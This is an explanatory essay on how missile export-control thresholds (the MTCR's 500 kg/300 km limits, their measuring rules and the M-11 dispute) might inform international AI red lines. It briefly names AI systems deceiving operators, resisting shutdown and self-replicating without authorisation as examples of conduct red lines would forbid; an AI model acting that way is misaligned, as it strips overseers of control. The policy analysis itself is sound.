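# Missile and Dual-Use Export Control Thresholds as a Model for AI Red Lines

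## Control lists and AI red lines: the background

An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses. For example, a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile can also move corrosive chemicals around a factory. One country's controls achieve little if the buyer can order the same pump from another country, so the states that make such goods form supplier groups. The members agree on a control list of items whose export needs a licence. Each government then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In the UK government's *UK export control list* (2025), a letter under an entry shows which international agreement the entry came from, M for the missile regime and W for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

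People who work on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in export control lists because the lists define a feared capability with a number. Since 2025, a broad campaign has asked governments to agree on AI red lines, which are limits on AI systems' capabilities, behavior, and uses that are meant to hold without exception. Such limits need a definition that rival governments can apply and get the same answer, and missile exporters have worked with one for nearly forty years.

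### Two supplier groups

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. It now has 35 members, including Russia and India. The MTCR (2017) *Annex Handbook*, the US government's guide to the control list, describes the regime as "an informal and voluntary association of countries". It is not a treaty and has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. Members change the list only by consensus, but they do not vote on one another's exports. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's exports and the regime has no penalties, although US law provides for sanctions against some exporters.

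The list has two categories. Category I covers the most sensitive items: complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg over 300 km (roughly the weight of an early nuclear warhead and the shortest distance for a strategic strike), their major subsystems, and the factories that make them. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, governments apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, whatever the buyer wants them for. On rare occasions they may approve a sale if the buyer's government gives binding assurances, but they may not approve exports of the factories "until further notice". Category II covers the rest, from propellants and gyroscopes to complete rockets that can fly 300 km with a lighter load. Governments judge these exports case by case, with more latitude.

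The Wassenaar Arrangement is broader, covering conventional arms and dual-use technology in general, with a list for each. It dates from July 1996 and succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It has a small secretariat in Vienna. It too works by consensus, and under its founding document each member has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to transfer or refuse an item. Members report certain transfers and refusals to one another, so a government can learn that another member has already turned a buyer away.

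The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list changes every year. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states and records new wording for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites. The members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. Each change then has to pass into national law, and Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* says that how each state interprets and applies an entry at that stage is crucial.

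These two groups look weak compared with arms control treaties. They have no inspectors and no court, and China belongs to neither. But their control lists are precise enough that engineers in Ottawa and Seoul, given the same drawings, should agree on whether an item is controlled.

### How a list entry works

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) runs to 82 pages. Its famous first entry, 1.A.1, covers complete rocket systems "capable of delivering" a payload of 500 kg or more over a range of 300 km or more. These systems, the item that the entry controls, include ballistic missiles, space launchers and the sounding rockets that scientists use to study the upper atmosphere. The entry describes the item by two parameters, or measurable properties: payload and range. The thresholds, the values at which the control begins to apply, are 500 kg and 300 km, and a rocket must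 be able to reach both.

The Annex puts "payload" and "range" in inverted commas to mark them as defined terms, and much of the precision comes from the definitions. Range is the greatest distance the system can travel in stable flight, measured over the Earth's surface. Under the technical notes, the assessor assumes full tanks, the trajectory that gives the longest flight, a standard atmosphere and no wind, and ignores any limits imposed by data links or operating rules. A drone's range is the one-way distance it can fly at its most fuel-efficient speed and height. Without such notes, a seller could bring a missile under the limit by quoting its range into a headwind. The notes on payload differ by type of vehicle. On a missile whose warhead separates, for example, the re-entry vehicle and its guidance equipment count towards the 500 kg.

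The words linking the item to the numbers matter as much as the numbers. "Capable of" means that the item is suitable for the purpose, even if nobody designed or adapted it for that purpose. The Annex's example is a memory circuit built to military specification, which would be "capable of" working in a missile's guidance system. "Specially designed" is far narrower and applies only to equipment with no other function. By choosing the first phrase for complete rockets, the members tied the control to what a rocket can inherently do rather than to its advertised specifications. They also agreed to account for the trade-off between range and payload. The handbook gives the case of a space launcher specified for satellites lighter than 500 kg. The same launcher might be able to send more than 500 kg further than 300 km, in which case it would meet the entry.

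Exclusions narrow what a control-list entry covers. The MTCR excludes manned aircraft, technology in the public domain, basic scientific research, and mass-market software that customers can install without help.

The rest of Item 1 depends on this first entry. Further entries cover the factories specially designed for such rockets, the software that runs the factories, and the technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use the listed goods. A single pair of numbers therefore sets the reach of several controls, so getting the pair wrong has wider consequences.

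A list can only include items its authors thought of, and buyers can choose items that fall just below a threshold. Governments therefore add catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items because of their intended use or user. The MTCR guidelines ask members to require a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for a missile that would carry weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose has to notify the authorities, who then decide whether a licence is necessary. The United States announced its own catch-all controls in December 1990, according to the US Department of Commerce.

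List-based and catch-all controls require different kinds of evidence. Applying a list means establishing technical facts, such as whether a rocket can fly 300 km. Applying a catch-all control means judging people, such as whether a purchasing agent's client is a weapons programme, usually from partial intelligence. The MTCR's members had to make more of these judgements after January 1993, when the regime's extension to missiles for chemical and biological weapons took effect. Such weapons can be light, so many more missiles could carry them and the 500 kg payload figure was of little help. The Arms Control Association describes the resulting assessments of a buyer's intentions as more difficult and more subjective.

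### The call for AI red lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines and to have them operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

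The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them. It leaves the definitions, which the MTCR's technical notes provide for missiles, to talks between scientists and diplomats. Its timetable was also less ambitious than its headline, because even if every step had gone to plan, 2026 would have ended with negotiations but no binding limits. The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement opening them.

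Some of this happened. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and the safety of children. This shows agreement on topics, though among people who had chosen to attend a meeting about red lines, and it falls well short of agreement on thresholds. The Geneva dialogue took place in July. In September, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had put the demand to the Human Rights Council. He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026).

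The agreement had almost certainly not been reached by the start of December 2026. On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the summit's Call to Action as mostly about investment in AI capacity in the Global South. A day later, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation would have to include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. His statement implies that no such baselines existed yet. In the United States, technology executives had signed an agreement with President Trump in September,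 which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation.

Part of the difficulty is that governments fear different things. In his introduction to an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg writes that states may agree that AI is risky but see the risks very differently, with the sharpest divide between developed and developing countries. He also mentions a recent setback for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a subject that UN bodies have discussed since 2013.

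### Three kinds of red line

The Global Call sorts its examples into uses and behaviours. The behaviours include both what a system can do and what it tends to do, and a comparison with control lists needs to separate the two.

A red line on capability concerns the most a system can do when someone directs it. The Call's examples include agents that can carry out a complete attack on well-defended infrastructure without human help, and systems that make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. A red line on tendency concerns what a system does without being asked, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. A red line on use restricts what people do with a system rather than the system itself. Examples include bans on giving AI authority over nuclear launch, using it for social scoring, and deploying chatbots that pass themselves off as human.

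Several of the Call's examples fall into more than one of these categories. One would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Suppose a model can copy itself to a new server when an engineer tells it to, and has never done so unprompted. It has the capability but has not shown the tendency, so the prohibition could be read as covering it or not. The persuasion example combines a capability (persuasion beyond that of human experts) with a use (manipulating large populations), so an inspector would have to establish both.

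A red line on an AI system's capabilities resembles an entry on a control list. A red line on its use resembles a catch-all control, which also depends on what somebody intends or does. Export control regimes offer no precedent for red lines on an AI system's tendencies, because a missile has no tendencies of its own.

Existing AI rules mostly restrict uses rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions on what an actor does with a system outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so, in the paper's words, "enforcement waits on harm". Missile controls are the closest model for prohibitions on capabilities, the rarer kind in these jurisdictions. Only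 22 percent of all the provisions mapped, including those that were not prohibitions, were in binding law. The study is a working paper and leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

### From a phrase to a number

Enforcing a capability line requires measuring the capability. A capability evaluation tests how well a model performs a type of task. Elicitation means getting the model to show the most it can do in that test. The harness is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation and the harness correspond loosely to the conditions in the MTCR's definition of range, which assumes full fuel tanks and no wind. The MTCR's members have agreed on those conditions, but there is no equivalent agreement for AI evaluations.

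IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It puts the burden on developers to demonstrate, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. This requires a line exact enough to test against. Developers already have their own capability thresholds, but these differ from company to company, and the Global Call proposes harmonising and strengthening them.

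The phrase "meaningful uplift" towards weapons of mass destruction recurs in this field. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The term "nuclear-capable missile" was just as vague until seven governments replaced it in 1987 with two numbers and a set of measuring rules. Whether "meaningful uplift" can be replaced in the same way depends on choices the phrase leaves open: who the people are, what task they attempt, what help they would have had anyway, and how large a gain counts as meaningful.

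Export control regimes restrict transfers between countries but do not forbid anyone to build the item, so they would differ from AI red lines even if the threshold were well chosen. The MTCR's guidelines apply to exports beyond a government's own jurisdiction, and several of its members make and deploy missiles far above the 300 km limit. India has worked on missiles of intercontinental range. As a matter of its own policy, the United States has asked some applicants to give up missiles at or above the threshold before joining, with exceptions that include Ukraine's Scuds. When MTCR members wanted restraint in development too, they promoted a separate instrument, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which is voluntary and sets no numerical limit on what a country may build.

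The Global Call's examples of AI red lines on self-replication and on systems that nobody can switch off would prohibit development itself, while most of the others prohibit only deployment, release or use. An export threshold applies at a border, when there is already a finished product or at least a design, and an identified buyer. Engineers can calculate a rocket's range from its design before anyone builds it, but AI developers learn what a model can do largely by training and testing it, and by then they may already have broken a ban on development.

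## How the missile limits were chosen and defined

The figures of 500 kg and 300 km came about nine years after the first alarms over missile programmes abroad, and agreement on how to measure them took another fifteen. The first American definition of a nuclear-capable missile contained no numbers.

### The programmes that alarmed Washington

American officials had watched other countries' rockets since the early 1960s, when Egypt and Israel were racing to build them, but the subject remained a minor concern until the late 1970s. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists four events that changed this. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, the only one of the four events that was openly a weapon test. In 1979, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy. India flew its SLV-3 space launcher in July 1980, and a West German company tested a rocket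 in Libya in 1981.

The Soviet Union was meanwhile supplying several Arab states with Scud-B missiles, which have a range of 280 km. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) says Washington worried less about these sales than about the countries that were learning to build their own rockets, chiefly Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. All five had civilian nuclear programmes, and Washington suspected them of military nuclear work as well.

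None of them could do it alone, so they bought components, know-how and machinery from a few industrial countries. Much of what they bought had ordinary civilian uses. In its 1980 annual report, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could collect American missile technology "component by component" through normal commercial licences.

Their dependence on foreign suppliers made export controls look promising. Richard Speier joined the Pentagon in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and run the MTCR. In *Complementary or Competitive?*, a 2004 speech, he argued that a missile can have hundreds of thousands of parts, which all have to work together the first time, despite heat, vibration and long storage. Suppliers can therefore hold up a programme by stopping enough of the parts, even if others get through.

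### A definition in words

On 30 November 1982 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 70 (NSDD-70), *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (White House, 1982). The directive made it American policy to hinder the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and ordered officials to seek the cooperation of other supplier nations.

NSDD-70 defines a nuclear-capable missile as an unmanned vehicle, rocket-powered or air-breathing (as cruise missiles are), that is equipped to deliver a nuclear warhead. The definition also covers unmanned vehicles that "could reasonably be modified" to carry such a warhead a significant distance, meaning beyond an immediate tactical area. It excludes conventional short-range missiles unless they contain technology that would matter for a longer-range missile aimed at ground targets.

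An official who applies this definition has to decide which modifications are reasonable, which distances are significant and where a tactical area ends. A single government could manage this ambiguity because an interagency group chaired by the State Department monitored transfers, and the President could exempt friendly countries, most obviously the United Kingdom. Seven governments with competing exporters had no such body to settle differences between them. One could have read "significant distance" as 200 km and another as 600 km, both in good faith, and the exporter under the stricter reading would have lost the sale.

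Two ideas in NSDD-70 carried over into the MTCR. Reagan's officials were to consider what a vehicle could do as well as what its owner had done with it, and to treat an "ostensibly civil" space programme as a possible route to a missile. But the directive was looser than the MTCR on civil technology. Although Bowen writes that it put civilian rocket technology under equal control, under its text agencies would generally approve dual-use exports that were clearly civil and clearly gave a missile programme no more than marginal help.

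### The talks of 1983–1987

The United States first approached the United Kingdom around the start of 1983. France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan soon joined, and all seven met for the first time that June. They negotiated in secret. The Canadian government later said the participants were the countries considered major suppliers of missile technology.

By that test, the Soviet Union should have been included in the talks, since it dominated the trade in complete missiles. American officials said they wanted to settle the rules with their closest allies first and invite others later. Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected the Soviet Union, which earned money and influence from its missile sales, to be uninterested or hostile.

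Ozga dates the seven governments' consensus to March 1985. They agreed to apply the restrictions before announcing them, but France delayed the announcement because it wanted American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. According to the Canadian government, the seven did not fully agree on the content of the guidelines until December 1986. They exchanged diplomatic notes on 16 April 1987, but France, Italy and West Germany still issued no formal statement that they were taking part.

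The negotiators considered the features of a treaty, such as binding rules and formal verification, and rejected them. Speier gives several reasons in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*. Missiles cannot all be treated alike, because an anti-tank or air-defence missile may help a weak country resist a strong one. Components are harder still, because they may fit acceptable and unacceptable missiles equally well. A CoCom-style body to review each case would have consumed enormous bureaucratic resources.

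Speier's remaining objection to a treaty was that countries that sign one want an assurance that whatever it does not prohibit is permitted. If the seven governments had put the 300 km limit in a treaty, selling a missile with a range of 290 km would have become explicitly lawful. Under an export policy, governments normally refuse sales at or above the limit and can still refuse sales below it.

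Speier also thinks that every such negotiation, including the MTCR's own, has temporarily increased the trade it was meant to reduce. Governments have few non-proliferation staff, and the talks take up their time. Governments also protest less about doubtful exports because they don't want to offend their negotiating partners. Meanwhile, exporters hurry to complete their deals before the new rules apply. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and anyone planning long negotiations over AI limits would have to take it into account.

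*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is the inside history of these years, a first-hand account that was long available only in a limited printing. In the foreword, Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, credits the outcome to working-level experts backed by officials just below cabinet rank. He also warns that the paper reflects its author's perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". The warning matters because the members keep their records confidential and many published explanations of the MTCR's limits go back to Speier.

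### Why 500 kg and 300 km

In *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*, as elsewhere, Speier explains that 500 kg is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where the negotiators thought nuclear weapons likely to be used. Bowen adds that the negotiators had mainly the Middle East in mind.

Ozga cites a background paper in which the Canadian government already gave nearly the same reasons on the day of the announcement. According to the paper, countries new to nuclear weapons would probably start with heavy, crude ones, and 300 km matched the distances in most of the theatres where a government might consider using a nuclear missile.

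The 500 kg payload limit was thus set on the assumption that the buyer is a state with its first bomb. An experienced nuclear power can make a much lighter warhead and deliver it with a smaller missile, so the limit would not contain such a state. For AI, the phrase "meaningful uplift" similarly leaves open which user the limit is meant for.

The Canadian paper also gives a third reason: the governments considered 300 km a convenient, workable and achievable basis for international export controls. The range limit was partly a number that seven suppliers could accept, though it is hard to tell from outside how much practicality changed it. Speier likewise said that the negotiators used numbers to get "a clear engineering definition" of the line between the two categories.

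Other limits would have been defensible. In May 1989 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, said he favoured lowering them to 200 kg and 150 km, and Soviet officials called the existing restrictions "inadequate and imperfect". Lower limits would have restricted more of the trade in smaller missiles. Members regularly sold such missiles to non-members, as Ozga points out, so they would have lost more business.

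The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* instead traces the 300 km limit to the performance of the Soviet Scud, which experts then regarded as the technological threshold for a missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead. It also connects the limits with the INF Treaty, the US–Soviet agreement to scrap ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

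The negotiators' version is better supported. One of the seven governments put it in writing the day the MTCR was announced, nearly eight months before the two superpowers signed the INF Treaty. The Scud explanation is also awkward because, if the Scud-B flies 280 km, a limit copied from it would have left it just outside the controls, unless the assessor also asked how far it could fly with a lighter warhead. Still, the Scud was the missile that Middle Eastern armies had, and the negotiators almost certainly considered it when they thought about distances in that region.

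### Space launchers in, aircraft out

The longest argument in the talks was about space launchers. It took the United States about 18 months to persuade the other six governments to control them as strictly as ballistic missiles. According to Bowen, those governments resisted because they would have to extend their controls from munitions to dual-use goods, would risk offending developing countries, and might damage legitimate space projects that they shared with countries outside the group.

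A space launcher and a ballistic missile use the same hardware, technology and factories, so a country that can buy one can build the other. For that reason, the seven governments agreed to control launchers as well as missiles. "In the end, all seven governments yielded to the laws of physics," Speier writes. One of the four events that had alarmed Washington was also the flight of an Indian space launcher. The governments included large sounding rockets for the same technical reason.

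Speier answered the charge of unfairness by arguing that a country can enjoy the benefits of space without owning the rocket, because it can buy launches in a competitive market. The United States had taken this approach in 1972, when it banned exports of launcher technology, subject to review of individual requests, and offered to launch other countries' satellites at cost. India was not persuaded, and called the regime discriminatory and an obstacle to developing states' economic progress.

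Speier's argument may also overstate how useful a space launcher is to a would-be missile power. In 1995 US intelligence analysts judged that converting a launcher into an intercontinental missile would involve obstacles "roughly as challenging" as those of building such a missile at home. But Bowen reports that a year later the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the analysts' estimate had presented this assumption and others as fact-based judgements. The analysts were also writing about intercontinental missiles, so their view is weak evidence about a missile that needs to fly only 300 km.

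The limits do not apply to manned aircraft, because the entries in the Annex cover only rockets and unmanned vehicles. A fighter-bomber can easily carry 500 kg further than 300 km, so it would be a Category I item if range and payload were the only criteria. At the press conference in April 1987, an American official said that missiles offered far greater speed and surprise than aircraft. He also said that there was "no feasible way" to control the world aircraft market as effectively, since it had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

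Bowen suspects that the second reason mattered more, which would mean the members set their limit to cover only the part of the danger they could control. A country with bombers can still deliver a crude bomb, and the MTCR does not restrict those aircraft.

### Numbers first, measuring rules fifteen years later

The 1987 Annex set limits of 500 kg for payload and 300 km for range but did not define either term or give a method for calculating them. The members added the definitions and the method at a plenary meeting in Warsaw from 24 to 27 September 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*.

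Cruise missiles had made the gap obvious. A jet-powered missile burns more fuel per kilometre in the dense air near the ground than at its best altitude. Suppose a missile can fly 250 km just above the waves and 400 km higher up (both figures are invented). Its seller could truthfully quote the lower figure and treat the missile as exportable. Speier told the association that some members of the regime had argued this way, calculating ranges at altitudes that did not suit the missile. The new definition required range to be calculated for the most fuel-efficient flight profile, which in Speier's view "closed some very important loopholes".

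The definition of range in the MTCR's current Annex starts from the "maximum capability based on the design characteristics of the system". Each measuring condition described earlier rules out one way of quoting a smaller range.

| Rule for measuring range | Figure that a seller can no longer use |
|---|---|
| Full load of fuel or propellant | The range with partly filled tanks |
| For rockets, the trajectory that gives the greatest range | The range on an unusually steep or flat path |
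| For drones and cruise missiles, the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude | The range in low-level flight |
| For drones and cruise missiles, one-way distance | The distance at which the vehicle must turn back |
| No allowance for operational restrictions or data links | The reach of the control signal, or a limit in the operating rules |
| Standard atmosphere, no wind | The range into a headwind |

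The one-way rule matters most for reconnaissance drones. An owner who wants the drone back can send it only half as far as its fuel would take it, but an attacker can use the full distance.

Payload is the total mass that the vehicle can carry or deliver and that it does not use to stay in flight. The notes list what counts for each type of vehicle. For a space launcher, payload includes the satellites, the adapters that hold them, and the small motors that push them into their final orbit. For a sounding rocket, it includes the instruments and the parachute that brings them down. For a cruise missile, it includes the warhead, its fuze, the supporting structures, jammers and decoys, and equipment that alters the missile's radar signature.

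The Annex counts much of this equipment as payload if engineers could remove it "without violating the structural integrity of the vehicle", because a bomb could take its place. For example, a hypothetical cruise missile with a 430 kg warhead and 80 kg of removable jammers and mountings would have a payload of 510 kg under the definition, even if its maker advertised 430 kg.

The definitions left some difficulties. The Arms Control Association notes that a cruise missile's maximum capability is hard to establish because its range and payload are relatively easy to modify. An assessor can calculate how far the missile flies on its existing tanks, but must still judge how much further a competent buyer could make it fly with larger ones, much as under NSDD-70.

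### Trading range against payload

A rocket flies further with a light load than with a heavy one, so a seller can keep the quoted range under 300 km by quoting it for a heavy warhead. A clause in the Annex's introduction addresses this by stating that a government reviewing an export "will take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. The clause applies to complete rockets and drones, and to listed parts, materials, software and technology that might go into them.

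As an example, a hypothetical missile weighs 1,100 kg without propellant or payload and carries 3,700 kg of propellant. Its exhaust velocity is 2,250 metres per second, and its maker advertises it with a 900 kg warhead.

The speed that a rocket gains depends on its exhaust velocity and on how much lighter it becomes as it burns its propellant. This is the rocket equation, here with a deduction for the speed lost to gravity and air resistance:

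v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁) − L

In this equation v is the speed when the engine stops, u is the exhaust velocity, m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass once the propellant is gone, and L is the loss, set at 700 metres per second. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. From that speed, the greatest distance that an unpowered object can travel over flat ground is

R = v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

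With the 900 kg warhead, the missile weighs 5,700 kg at launch and 2,000 kg when the propellant is gone. The ratio is 2.85, and its natural logarithm is 1.047. Multiplying that by 2,250 gives 2,356 metres per second, and subtracting the losses leaves 1,656. The range is about 280 km, which is under the limit.

Now replace the warhead with one of 500 kg and change nothing else.

| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass at burnout | Speed at burnout | Range |
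|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 kg | 5,700 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,656 m/s | 280 km |
| 700 kg | 5,500 kg | 1,800 kg | 1,813 m/s | 335 km |
| 500 kg | 5,300 kg | 1,600 kg | 1,995 m/s | 406 km |

The missile can carry 500 kg to 406 km, so it is a Category I item, although its maker never advertised a range above 280 km. Reducing the payload to 500 kg raises the final speed by only a fifth, but range depends on the square of the speed, so it grows by 45 percent. The missile can reach 300 km with any payload lighter than about 820 kg.

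Because range always falls as payload rises, an assessor only needs to calculate the missile's greatest range with a payload of exactly 500 kg. If that range is 300 km or more, the missile meets the entry.

The calculation leaves out several factors. It treats the missile as a single stage with a constant exhaust velocity that burns all its propellant. It assumes the same losses for every payload, although a lighter missile accelerates faster and loses a different amount. The range formula assumes a flat Earth with no air resistance after the engine stops, and it ignores the height and distance the missile has covered by then. A lighter nose also shifts the centre of gravity backwards, so engineers might have to rebalance the missile to keep it stable. A licensing authority would use a trajectory simulation instead.

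The shortcuts do not change the answer in this case, because the losses would have to be about 980 metres per second rather than 700 to bring the range with a 500 kg payload down to 300 km. For a missile with a calculated range of 305 km, a small difference in the drag estimate could change the category, and the Annex does not specify which simulation to use or how much error to allow.

### Inherent capability

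The definitions and the trade-off clause both classify a missile by its inherent capability, regardless of what its maker advertises or its owner intends. NSDD-70 began this approach by referring to vehicles that someone could reasonably modify, and the Annex made capability something an engineer can calculate.

The limits apply even to missile defence. Most interceptors, which are built to shoot down other missiles, fall below the limits, but Israel's Arrow exceeds them. Speier points out that in one demonstration an Arrow stood in for the attacking missile, for another Arrow to intercept. He also lists five countries, including India, Iran and Iraq, that adapted the SA-2, a large Soviet air-defence missile, for attack. Given such cases, he argues against relaxing the rules for friendly purposes, because once governments blurred this limit they would struggle to set another.

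If this principle were applied to AI, a developer's terms of use would not count in a model's favour, because they are an operational restriction. A model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. It resembles a restriction on use, but it is also part of how the developer built the model, and the Annex's phrase "design characteristics" would not settle which category it belongs to.

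Classifying by capability restricts many harmless items. Exports of weather rockets, satellite launchers and large reconnaissance drones face the same presumption of denial as exports of missiles with warheads. The treatment of drones later caused a long dispute among the members' own exporters and governments. The members also could not rely on capability alone for long, because when they extended the rules to chemical and biological weapons in 1993, they had to consider the buyer's intentions again.

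## How the missile limits held up in practice

A payload limit makes sense for nuclear weapons because every bomb needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Chemical and biological agents have no minimum weight, according to *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older MTCR handbook, so lowering the 500 kg limit would not have solved the problem for them.

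### A test of intended use

In January 1993 the members added a second test, based on the buyer's intended use. The guidelines in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) extended the strong presumption of denial beyond Category I to any other item on the list and to any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government judged that the buyer meant to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

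The government has to base this judgement on "all available, persuasive information". Officials consider the buyer's missile and space programmes, its assurances about how it will use the item, and how much the sale would help it develop a delivery system. But each government decides for itself what counts as persuasive. A government that wants the sale can say the intelligence is weak, and its partners cannot disprove this with a calculation, as they could a claim about range. The test nevertheless remains almost word for word in the MTCR's current guidelines, which also require officials to consider whether terrorists might get hold of the item.

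The members also put smaller missiles on the control list. Item 19 of the MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) covers rockets and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. It sets no minimum payload, and everything in it belongs to Category II.

Entry 19.A.3 also has no range threshold. It covers drones that can navigate by themselves, or that an operator can fly beyond the range of sight, if they have an aerosol-spraying system with a capacity of more than 20 litres or are designed or modified to take one. Tank volume is a proxy for the ability to spread a chemical or biological agent.

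| What the exporter wants to sell | Rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Item 1, Category I | Strong presumption of denial |
| A rocket or drone that can fly 300 km, but only with a lighter load | Items 19.A.1 and 19.A.2, Category II | Case by case |
| A shorter-range drone with a spraying system of more than 20 litres | Item 19.A.3, Category II | Case by case |
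| Any missile that the government believes the buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction | Guidelines | Strong presumption of denial |

A 20-litre tank is a crude proxy, because the Annex's examples of aerosols are pesticides for crop dusting and dry chemicals for cloud seeding. A farm drone with a 40-litre tank and automatic navigation therefore meets the entry. To limit the burden on ordinary business, the members exempted model aircraft and left spraying drones out of Item 19's controls on factories and technology. A company needs a licence to export the finished drone, but Item 19 does not stop it from sharing the knowledge of how to build one.

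### The M-11

The best-documented dispute over the limits themselves concerned China's M-11 missile. It emerged in 1988 that China had developed two ballistic missiles for export, the M-9, with a range of 600 km, and the M-11, with a range of 280 km. The M-9 was plainly over the 300 km limit, but China argued that the M-11's range put it under.

The American reply depended on the trade-off between range and payload. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) gives the M-11's reported performance as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. The United States argued that the missile would fly further than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. The simplified formula used earlier supports this argument. In that formula, range grows with the square of speed, so the M-11 needed only about 3.5 percent more speed to get from 280 to 300 km. Removing 200 kg of payload from the hypothetical missile increased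 its speed by more than 9 percent.

China was not a member of the MTCR, but it had promised orally in November 1991 and in writing in February 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines. It knew that the United States thought the guidelines covered the M-11 missile. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese and Pakistani organisations for trade in parts related to the M-11. For two years, the sanctions denied the Chinese organisations new American licences for items on the MTCR list.

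The two governments settled the question of principle on 4 October 1994. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the United States would lift the sanctions, and China would stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. A missile would count if it could generate enough energy to do this, whatever range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised. For complete missiles of this type, China's promise was stricter than the MTCR's rule, which allowed rare exceptions.

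According to *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994), Secretary of State Warren Christopher explained inherent capability more broadly, saying it covered any missile that could be modified to meet the threshold. An engineer can apply the State Department's wording using the missile's mass, propellant and engine, but Christopher's version also requires officials to decide how much modification to assume. Many short-range missiles would meet the threshold if they were given a longer fuel tank.

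The two governments had agreed on a principle but had not publicly agreed that it covered the M-11. Wolfsthal noted a few weeks later that Chinese officials had never mentioned the missile in their statements or conceded that the limits applied to it. American officials privately worried that this would cause trouble. A larger gap was that the agreement banned exports of complete missiles, while the sanctions had been about components. The United States could only say that it hoped for a later commitment on those. Bowen writes that by August 1996 news had emerged that China was still supplying blueprints and equipment for an M-11 factory in Pakistan. China did not formally promise to withhold components and technology until November 2000, according to Scoblic's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (2000).

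Wolfsthal doubts that the definition was the real cause of the quarrel. China worried less about missiles than about its neighbours' fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover, and in 1992 the United States had agreed to sell 150 F-16s to Taiwan. He thinks China may have transferred the M-11s in response to that sale. In 1995 a Chinese vice foreign minister used the omission of aircraft to argue against the missile controls, calling it a double standard to restrict missiles but not fighters when both can carry a nuclear bomb.

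### Missiles built to fit

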